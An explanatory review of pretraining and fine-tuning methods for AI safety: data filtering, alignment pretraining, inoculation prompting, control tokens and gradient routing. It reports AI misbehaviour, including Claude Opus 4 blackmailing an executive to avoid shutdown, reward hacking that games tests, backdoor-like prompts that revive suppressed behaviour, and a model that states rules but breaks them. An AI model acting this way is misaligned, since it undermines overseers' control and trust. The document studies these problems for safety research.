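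The filtered models sometimes misread familiar words. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model replied that a cold typically occurs below 40°F. The two token-filtered models also wrote about low temperatures. They had learned "cold" as a word about weather, with nothing to indicate that it had another meaning. Someone who wants dangerous information can describe it in everyday words, and a model that refuses only what looks strange could miss the request. It might also refuse a harmless question about an obscure craft or a rare language. Rathi and Radford's general requests were mostly on common subjects, so they don't test for such mistaken refusals.

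O'Brien and colleagues think a model may need exposure to harmful text to resist harmful dispositions, but that filtering can prevent it from acquiring precise knowledge. When they tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, the models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and a few harmful examples in the prompt could also get past their safeguards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding examples of well-behaved AI improved behaviour more than only removing discussion of misbehaving AI.

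O'Brien and colleagues explain when a filter can stop a model from doing something, while Rathi and Radford explain when a filtered model can still learn to refuse. Both explanations can be true, and they agree about viruses and insults. They have different implications for cases such as a hate group's private slang. The words are unfamiliar, so a model that had never trained on them could easily learn to flag them. But removing them from the training data wouldn't make the model any less likely to write the same abuse in ordinary words.

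### Untested combinations

No one has yet run both experiments on the same content, so the proposed reconciliation is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues varied the amount of text with a particular tone, while Rathi and Radford removed a subject, and the two teams used different models, corpora and measures of success. A direct test would apply token removal to abusive language, then check how well the model learns to refuse abusive requests. The reverse test would add medical text in steps of 5% and check whether some amount works best. Either test would show whether the kind of content matters as much as both explanations assume.

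Both studies also used small models that answer without reasoning first. A current model can reason before it replies, and might work out from context that a polite sentence is a threat. It might then need fewer examples, as Wu predicted.

Neither study measured how well a model helps someone who has encountered harmful content and wants advice about it. A teenager may paste in messages from an older man and ask whether they are normal. A moderator may need to know why a joke is aimed at a particular minority, and a nurse may ask whether a patient's symptoms suggest poisoning. A model would fail these people by refusing, or by answering politely but missing the danger. Wu also wanted a model to go beyond refusal and answer a racist thesis with a good argument against it, but neither team asked its models to do that.

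## Texts about misbehaving AI

The web contains many texts about AI systems that deceive or attack people. Some are fiction, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. Others are newspaper columns, forum arguments and research papers on how a real system might turn against its developers. Most of these texts are neither abusive nor dangerous in themselves, and their writers often mean them as warnings. But a model trained on them may learn that AI systems deceive or attack people, and post-training then teaches the model that it is an AI system.

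Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described this worry in March 2025 as self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the aims of the people who build or use it. Turner hypothesizes that descriptions of such systems in training data help produce them.

### How a description could become a habit

A base model can continue a text in almost any voice, because it has learned to predict many kinds of speaker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a popular theory that post-training assembles the assistant's character from characters the model already knows, and that the assistant inherits their traits. If most of the AI characters in the training data lie to their makers, some of that dishonesty could carry over to the assistant. The experiment with the invented chatbot Pangolin showed that a model can act on a mere description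 of how a system behaves, which is a case of out-of-context reasoning.

Even a short story about misbehaving AI, with no technical detail, can affect a model's disposition without adding to its knowledge. Developers can counter this effect by removing such texts or by adding better examples, because a model's impression of how AI systems usually behave depends on the balance of examples in its training data. If they are worried about specific facts, such as how a monitor works, they have to remove those facts from the data, because adding text about honest AI doesn't make a model forget them.

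### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

Anthropic has blamed this kind of text for the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025. In one test, the model monitored email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. It learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and it tried to blackmail him, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) recounts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that other companies' models sometimes did similar things in such fictional dilemmas.

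Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks models resorted to blackmail mainly because of "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." That would explain why models from different companies behaved alike, since they all train on much the same web. But the similarity could also come from the scenario, which was the same for every model and gave each an obvious reason to use blackmail.

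Anthropic then tried several remedies. Training the model on prompts very similar to the blackmail test made blackmail much rarer, but didn't improve the model's results on a separate automated assessment. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public summary, two other kinds of text did improve the model's behaviour, although neither resembled any of the tests. These were documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and fiction about AI systems behaving admirably.

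The success of these stories fits Turner's hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because good examples might improve a model's behavior regardless of what made it misbehave. To find the cause of the misbehavior, a developer would have to train the same model again without the stories about evil AI. That would be very expensive for a model of Claude's size, so the evidence comes from smaller models.

### Training with and without talk of AI

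In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model trained on the unfiltered data. The second trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could afford only one run of each.

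The blocklist was deliberately broad. It removed any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organization or a fictional machine such as Skynet, or used a general term such as "LLM" or "transformer". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "dangerous" or "kills". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

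The researchers had tuned the list on 529 documents they labelled by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted that it would also catch a lot of harmless text. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking. The filtered model therefore trained on very little about AI of any kind, including neutral and flattering descriptions.

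To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but useful to the AI. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Both actions are written out, so a model needs no special knowledge to choose between them, and the questions mainly test its disposition.

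Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. The invented documents described situations like the ones in this first group, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each type per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. These held-out questions test whether a model learned anything beyond the situations in the documents.

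The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. A model that guessed would score 50%. The base models were told they were AIs, while the post-trained models in the table got only the question and instructions for answering it.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
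| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Removed, then good examples added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

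The base models mostly behaved as Turner's hypothesis predicts. Removing talk of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and the drop was slightly larger on the held-out questions. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate to 51% on the main questions but had no effect on the held-out ones. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, lowering the rate to 9% on the main questions and 6% on the held-out ones.

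The unfiltered model's 45% is close to what guessing would give. The researchers asked every question with the two actions in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Of the models they trained, the unfiltered one had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore come from ignoring the question, and filtering may have improved its disposition by less than 14 points.

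The results after post-training include more direct evidence for the hypothesis. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41%, and from 29% to 39% on the held-out questions. It raised the filtered model's rates by about one point at most. This is what should happen if ordinary web text had led the unfiltered model to associate AI assistants with bad behavior. But the hypothesis doesn't easily explain why the sentence made no difference to the model trained on bad examples throughout.

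### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference optimization. This reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 points to 4 on the main questions. More of the benefit of good examples remained. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples throughout made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

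The model trained on bad examples throughout ended up at 27%, better than both the unfiltered and filtered models. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their 4chan results.

That can't be the whole explanation. When the team added the bad examples only in midtraining, the post-trained model was at 45%, 10 points worse than the unfiltered one. The model with bad examples throughout had also begun to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of bad examples in its data hadn't changed. The researchers couldn't explain this, and they trained each model only once, so the result might not replicate.

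Even the effect of the good examples looks less remarkable beside the results of other developers' models. On the main questions, the best of the post-trained models in the table made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 15% for Olmo 3, which is about the same size, and 17% for Olmo 2. Both Olmo models trained on far more text and had more thorough post-training, so good ordinary training may already provide much of the same benefit.

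### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

A developer could do both, but the last row of the table suggests that filtering adds little once the good examples are included. Filtering lowered the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the combination was slightly worse than good examples alone. The researchers concluded that the small benefit didn't justify the work of filtering or the loss of useful text.

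Adding good examples reduced general ability somewhat more than filtering did. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven standard benchmarks and the filtered model 48%. The model trained with good examples throughout averaged 45%, with the largest drops in elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. Its training data was also in a different order, which may account for part of the difference.

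The content of the good examples also matters. The researchers tried two collections of fiction in place of the invented documents, and both worked much less well. One consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The researchers point out that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, but they acknowledge that the invented documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

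Thousands of documents that describe a test question's situation and show the right choice resemble the paraphrased answers that contaminate other benchmarks. The held-out questions partly address this concern, because good examples lowered the rate on those too. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, drawing on writing about the same risks. The low scores show that the training worked on new dilemmas of this kind, but they are weaker evidence of how the trained model would behave in a different kind of situation.

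Anthropic's stories worked even though they were unlike its tests, so the two results seem to conflict. A much larger model may be better at drawing a general lesson from a story. Anthropic also combined its stories with documents about the constitution, and it concluded that demonstrations of good behaviour often aren't enough unless the model learns the reasons for it.

### Early or late

In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of which were good examples. Its rate of misaligned choices fell to 0.9%, then rose to 15% after post-training, nearly as low as when good examples were used throughout. They concluded that adding good examples late provides most of the benefit, so a developer could use them to improve a model that has already been through pretraining.

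Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents, with an assistant considering the preceding text in light of a written constitution. They compared models trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only at the end. The early models followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, while the late models hardly improved on either measure. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, which had also trained on five times as much text.

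Adding reflections late in training was enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, though. Late training may be sufficient when the test resembles the added text, while broader habits take longer to form, which would fit both studies. The added text also differed, since reflections demonstrate how the assistant itself should respond to all sorts of text, whereas Tice's documents describe what other AI systems did. Minder and colleagues also wrote their post-training examples in the same voice as the reflections, and much of the benefit disappeared when they used ordinary examples.

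### Whether answers predict conduct

A model that chooses the right answers on a multiple-choice test may still misbehave when it has tools and a task to finish. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak for realistic tests of this, so the researchers checked their questions in other ways. GPT-5.2 made misaligned choices less than 1% of the time when it answered as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the questions have clear answers, but also that a capable model can tell which answer the examiners want, so a good score from such a model would be weak evidence that it is aligned.

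Their other, more reassuring check showed that the test can detect at least one kind of broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers did this to their own models, the models made far more misaligned choices on the questions. The model with good examples, however, was no better protected than the others. After training on risky financial advice, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Harmless fine-tuning, on Python and multiple-choice questions, barely changed any model's scores.

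*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose answers did not match its actions. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which one mattered.

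When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. An evaluator who only asked questions would have missed the change, because the two models answered questions about the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred the rules to profit.

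Reinforcement learning had much the same effect on a model that reasons before it acts. The model often considered the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, but then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The experiment used invented rules, and most versions of the models had only one training run. But real post-training data probably also includes some examples that reward the wrong thing, and in the experiment very few such examples were enough to outweigh a large collection of documents.

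### What the companies found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the hypothesis on the company's own models. As Baines and colleagues summarize it, the effects of the added documents tended to disappear when the models learned to reason, and there were no clear improvements on more realistic tests of chat and agents. The documents did help in chat during the early steps of reinforcement learning, and in a few agent tests that closely matched the documents' subject.

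In most of OpenAI's settings, documents about misbehaving AI improved behaviour about as much as documents about well-behaved AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply imitates the AI systems in its training data. It fits better with the 27% result from Tice's experiment, and suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the concepts familiar to the model, whether the examples are good or bad. If so, removing documents about misbehaving AI could make a model behave worse.

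Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution improved agents' behaviour in situations the documents didn't cover, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Anthropic first trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. The documents made agents misbehave less often, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

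Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the companies' results. Anthropic's fine-tuning taught the same behaviour as its documents. Baines and colleagues also found that documents helped when the fine-tuning examples agreed with them. In one test, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but didn't cover two of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, and 19% of the time if it hadn't. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

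### Objections to removing the text

Filtering could cause problems that a test of two-way choices wouldn't reveal. One concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a programming model might write code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. If a developer removes every discussion of reward hacking from the training data, the model will probably try it less often at first. But the model makes a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning, and if one of them exploits a flaw, the reward will make it more likely to do so again.

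One commenter on Tice's experiment argued that such a model could turn out worse than one that knew about reward hacking from the start. Engineers who write about reward hacking often treat an exploit as the predictable result of a badly designed task. A model trained on their discussions can learn the exploit without concluding much about itself. A model that hasn't seen those discussions may know of nothing closer to the exploit than ordinary cheating, so practising it may teach the model to be a cheat in general. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that an exploit is allowed, relies on the same reasoning.

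The commenter also argued more broadly that the filter would remove much of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad, so the model would often have to guess how its developers would see an action. Tice's experiment couldn't detect either problem because its post-training didn't include reinforcement learning. A direct test would remove only the discussion of reward hacking from the training data, train the model on tasks with known flaws, and then check how it behaves in other situations.

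Tice's team replied that it doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Its main concern was that a filtered model would reason poorly about AI. Suppose a legislator asks an assistant whether a proposed audit would catch a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. A model trained without any text about such systems could misunderstand the question. Giving safety researchers a separate copy of the model trained with the missing text included, as some have proposed for details of oversight, wouldn't help the legislator. A search tool might, though the user or the model would first have to identify what to search for.

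Other critics think the hypothesis is about the wrong danger. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. It could work this out without having read any stories about evil computers. On this view, filtering would mostly remove the clumsy misbehaviour of today's models, which at least lets developers see that something is wrong, and would leave the more serious kind for later. Training texts and this kind of reasoning could both cause misbehaviour, and reducing one cause would still be worthwhile. But experiments on models that can only choose between two written options can't show how much of the danger comes from each.

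Developers could keep texts about misbehaving AI and give the assistant a different identity. Tice's team added stories to the training data about a virtuous character with an invented name that appeared nowhere else in the data. When the researchers told the model that it was this character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model did. But they had also removed the discussion of AI from this model's training data, so the result doesn't show that the new identity would work alongside the full text.

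None of these objections is a strong argument against a narrow filter for details of oversight. *Alignment Pretraining* recommends adding good examples and putting existing discussions of misalignment in context, but suggests that developers may still want to remove especially sensitive material, such as detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's written reasoning.

Turner would rather have developers change their training data, and doesn't think people should stop writing about the risks. If a few authors stopped, it would make no noticeable difference among trillions of tokens, and the famous stories are already widespread. Good examples are also cheap to produce. The team paid about $500 for a billion tokens of invented documents, so the half billion it added to its finished base model would have cost around $250.

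## Keeping harmful content but changing how it is learned

Developers can add texts about well-behaved AI to outweigh the bad examples that remain in the training data. They can also change what a model learns from the harmful text itself. They can label it, rewrite it, train on it with a prompt that explains it, or confine what the model learns from it to parameters that they later delete. Each method is meant to let the model learn something useful, such as how to recognize abuse, without keeping harmful habits or knowledge.

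### Labelling good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a control token before it to mark it as good or bad. The model trained on all of the text in the usual way, so it learned which kind of sentence follows each token. When the model is used, the developer starts every text with the good token, and the model continues with sentences of that kind.

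The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, mostly to compare this method with others. They had each model write 4,096 samples, and the classifier estimated how likely each sample was to be toxic. The estimates averaged 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with control tokens. Filtering out the most toxic documents and repeating the rest also made the output much less toxic, but control tokens reduced toxicity further, with less loss of general ability. The model trained with control tokens was even slightly better than the ordinary model at guessing the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse.

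Labels worked best when the model trained with them from the start. In a similar experiment on private data, models produced 0.0013 personal details per character of output when they trained with labels throughout pretraining, and 0.0018 when the labels began halfway through.

The main weakness is that the model still learns to write toxic text, and anyone with the weights can prompt it to do so by typing the bad token. Ordinary prompts can work too. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to provoke toxic replies and refine them over ten rounds. The labelled model stayed far less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score was still rising at the end. They didn't test how well the labelled model recognizes toxicity, though that ability is the main reason to keep toxic text in the data.

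### Rewriting unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining* changed the text itself. It scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks, in formats such as lectures and podcasts. The model turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into articles about the ethics of the request.

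The rewritten text alone made a model safer, and adding the refusals and articles helped more. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
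| The same, with refusals and articles on ethics | 20.0% |

General ability hardly changed. The model trained on raw text averaged 42.8% on nine standard benchmarks, and the one trained with all the added material averaged 42.9%. But the researchers added each type of material on top of the previous ones and never tested raw web text plus refusals without the rewriting, so the results don't show how much the rewriting matters once a model has trained on refusals.

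They also tried a form of labelling, scattering a warning token through unsafe passages. As the model writes, a search procedure can check how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the warning token and drop the riskiest half. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the token was in the pretraining data, and about 30% when the researchers added it only during fine-tuning. This agrees with the finding by Korbak and colleagues that labels work better when added early in training. Someone running an open-weight model can leave out the search.

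Rewriting can lose facts that a model should know. *Safety Pretraining* includes an example in which a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The part of the conversation printed in the paper gives neither the town nor the year. The model that did the rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B, could also misjudge harmless text. When the researchers tried it as a safety scorer, it rated an article about a student's motorized sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, partly on the grounds that the article suggested self-harm.

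For weapons knowledge, the greater danger is that rewriting keeps too much. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite text as lectures to train their filter, they told it to keep all the technical terms and numerical data. A warning at the top of such a lecture wouldn't stop a model from learning the method the lecture describes. Rewriting therefore suits text whose harm comes from its tone or attitude rather than its facts.

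### Asking for the flaw during training

Fine-tuning examples can teach a useful skill and a bad habit at once. For example, programming answers may use correct Python syntax but cheat on the tests, and filtering out those answers also removes the Python they teach. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples and adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, in this case to cheat on the tests. The developer fine-tunes the model on these altered examples and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

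Two teams developed the method at the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a harmless habit in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples and trained again, the model reliably answered in French without that instruction.

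The likely explanation is that training changes a model only as much as is needed to predict the examples. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the model already gives a Spanish answer a high probability, so training does little to make it speak Spanish everywhere. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character who writes in capitals.

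In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more serious flaws. They trained a model on programming answers that all worked only for the test case shown in the question, a form of cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, so it had learned something useful from the examples without learning to cheat. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. They tried five instructions to be abusive during training. With four of them, the model's later replies were less abusive than those of a model that had trained without such an instruction and was told to be respectful.

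A developer can choose an instruction by checking, before training, how strongly it brings out the flaw. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation of this strength with how well the instruction worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers.

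The developer also has to know about the flaw in advance, and the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to produce the bad behaviour when asked, and one of them also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests.

### When the behaviour comes back

A model trained with inoculation can still show the bad behaviour when certain prompts trigger it. Tan and colleagues had noticed this, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied it in detail in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

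In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of those 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time when asked without the instruction.

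With the instruction restored, the models gave the name almost every time. Prompts that testers would be unlikely to try could also bring the behaviour back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others give the name 90% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, triggered it. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only under prompts very close to it, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the wording.

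These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's experience. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. Anthropic measured this without the inoculation prompt, though, so its tests weren't designed to find this kind of trigger. In reinforcement learning, a model also trains on its own answers, which appears to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with an inoculation prompt to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.

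Anthropic's models also reason in writing during training. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only a small part of the improvement.

Later work has looked for what causes these triggers and how to fix them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive the behaviour produce activations close to those produced by the inoculation prompt. A developer could use this to search for dangerous prompts, but would still need a list of candidates. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes replacing an ordinary instruction with an invented token. Telling the model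 that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the token, still made it behave worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the model sees the inoculation prompt but learns to answer as it would without it. To be useful, that training would also have to work on triggers the developer hasn't thought of.

Diluting flawed data with good examples is a simpler way of keeping it, but it has the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. The researchers still found an effect when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. An imperfect filter also leaves a diluted mixture, and evaluators who don't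 know what the filter missed are unlikely to guess which prompts to test.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Unlike these methods, gradient routing removes dangerous knowledge from a model, but only after the model has trained on it. For every training example, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to block parts of this calculation so that a chosen kind of text changes only a chosen part of the model. The developer can then delete that part.

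Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles, which could include text whose label was uncertain, trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

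Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as from any other. With gradient routing, the labelled examples have already made the reserved parameters good at predicting the unwanted subject. When the model then trains on an unlabelled document about that subject, those parameters contribute much of the prediction and receive much of the update, an effect the researchers call absorption. The developer later deletes those parameters, which removes what they learned from the document.

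They measured leakage with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English are much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology, so leakage could be higher for a real weapons filter.

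The researchers trained models on Wikipedia to compare gradient routing with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance as ordinary training.

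Routing gave little more protection than filtering against someone who retrains the model. The routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million with the weak one. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. These figures are far higher than the 100,000 tokens that Glarou and Jaggi needed to restore a larger model's medical knowledge. Part of the gap may come from the size of the training steps, since each step in this experiment used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than Glarou and Jaggi used in total.

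Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small have learned too little for a test of weapons knowledge. They expect a routed model, like a filtered one, to use dangerous information in its prompt. Deleting the reserved parameters may also remove some of the model's ability to recognize the subject, so a developer would probably still have to teach it which requests to refuse.

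### Separate versions for the public and for vetted users

O'Brien and others propose offering a filtered model to the public and one trained on all the text to registered scientists. A developer could train both from the start, which would nearly double the largest expense. Training the filtered model further on the missing text would take much less compute, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn less from text introduced only after pretraining.

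If the developer can restore the missing knowledge with a little fine-tuning on the removed text, so can anyone else who has the filtered model's weights and similar text. A filter that is hard to undo also makes the scientists' version expensive to train.

Gradient routing breaks this link, because one training run produces both versions. The full version includes the reserved parameters, and the developer deletes them to make the public version. The developer can switch between the two without further training, while an attacker with only the public version has to retrain it. But the reserved parameters are a small file. If the public version is open-weight and someone steals that file, anyone could put the knowledge back into any copy without training.

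However the developer makes the full version, it has to check who uses that version and protect it from theft. The developer also has to decide who qualifies for access, and a university virologist is easier to verify than a good amateur or a researcher in a country with no public register of scientists.

### What each method leaves for an attacker

The methods differ most in how much effort an attacker with the weights would need. With control tokens or inoculation prompting, the right prompt may be enough. With gradient routing, the attacker needs suitable text and some computing time, as with ordinary filtering.

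| Method | What it preserves | What someone with the weights could recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Knowledge, general ability and probably recognition | Toxic writing, by typing the token for bad text | Classifying the whole corpus |
| Rewriting and refusals | Many of the facts, with context | Any dangerous facts that the rewriting kept | Generating about 100 billion tokens of new text |
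| Inoculation prompting | The useful skill in flawed examples | The flaw, with a prompt like the one used in training | Finding an instruction that works |
| Gradient routing | Neighbouring subjects and text with uncertain labels | The deleted subject, after about as much retraining as with a strict filter | 5% to 6% more compute |
| Separate versions | All the knowledge, for vetted users | The removed subject by retraining the public version, or everything from a stolen full version | Vetting users, guarding the full version and sometimes a second training run |

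The developer of a hosted model can close some of these gaps. It can strip the token that marks bad text from everything users type, because that token has no other use. But it can't strip an inoculation trigger such as a request to be funny while roleplaying, because many users make that request for ordinary reasons.
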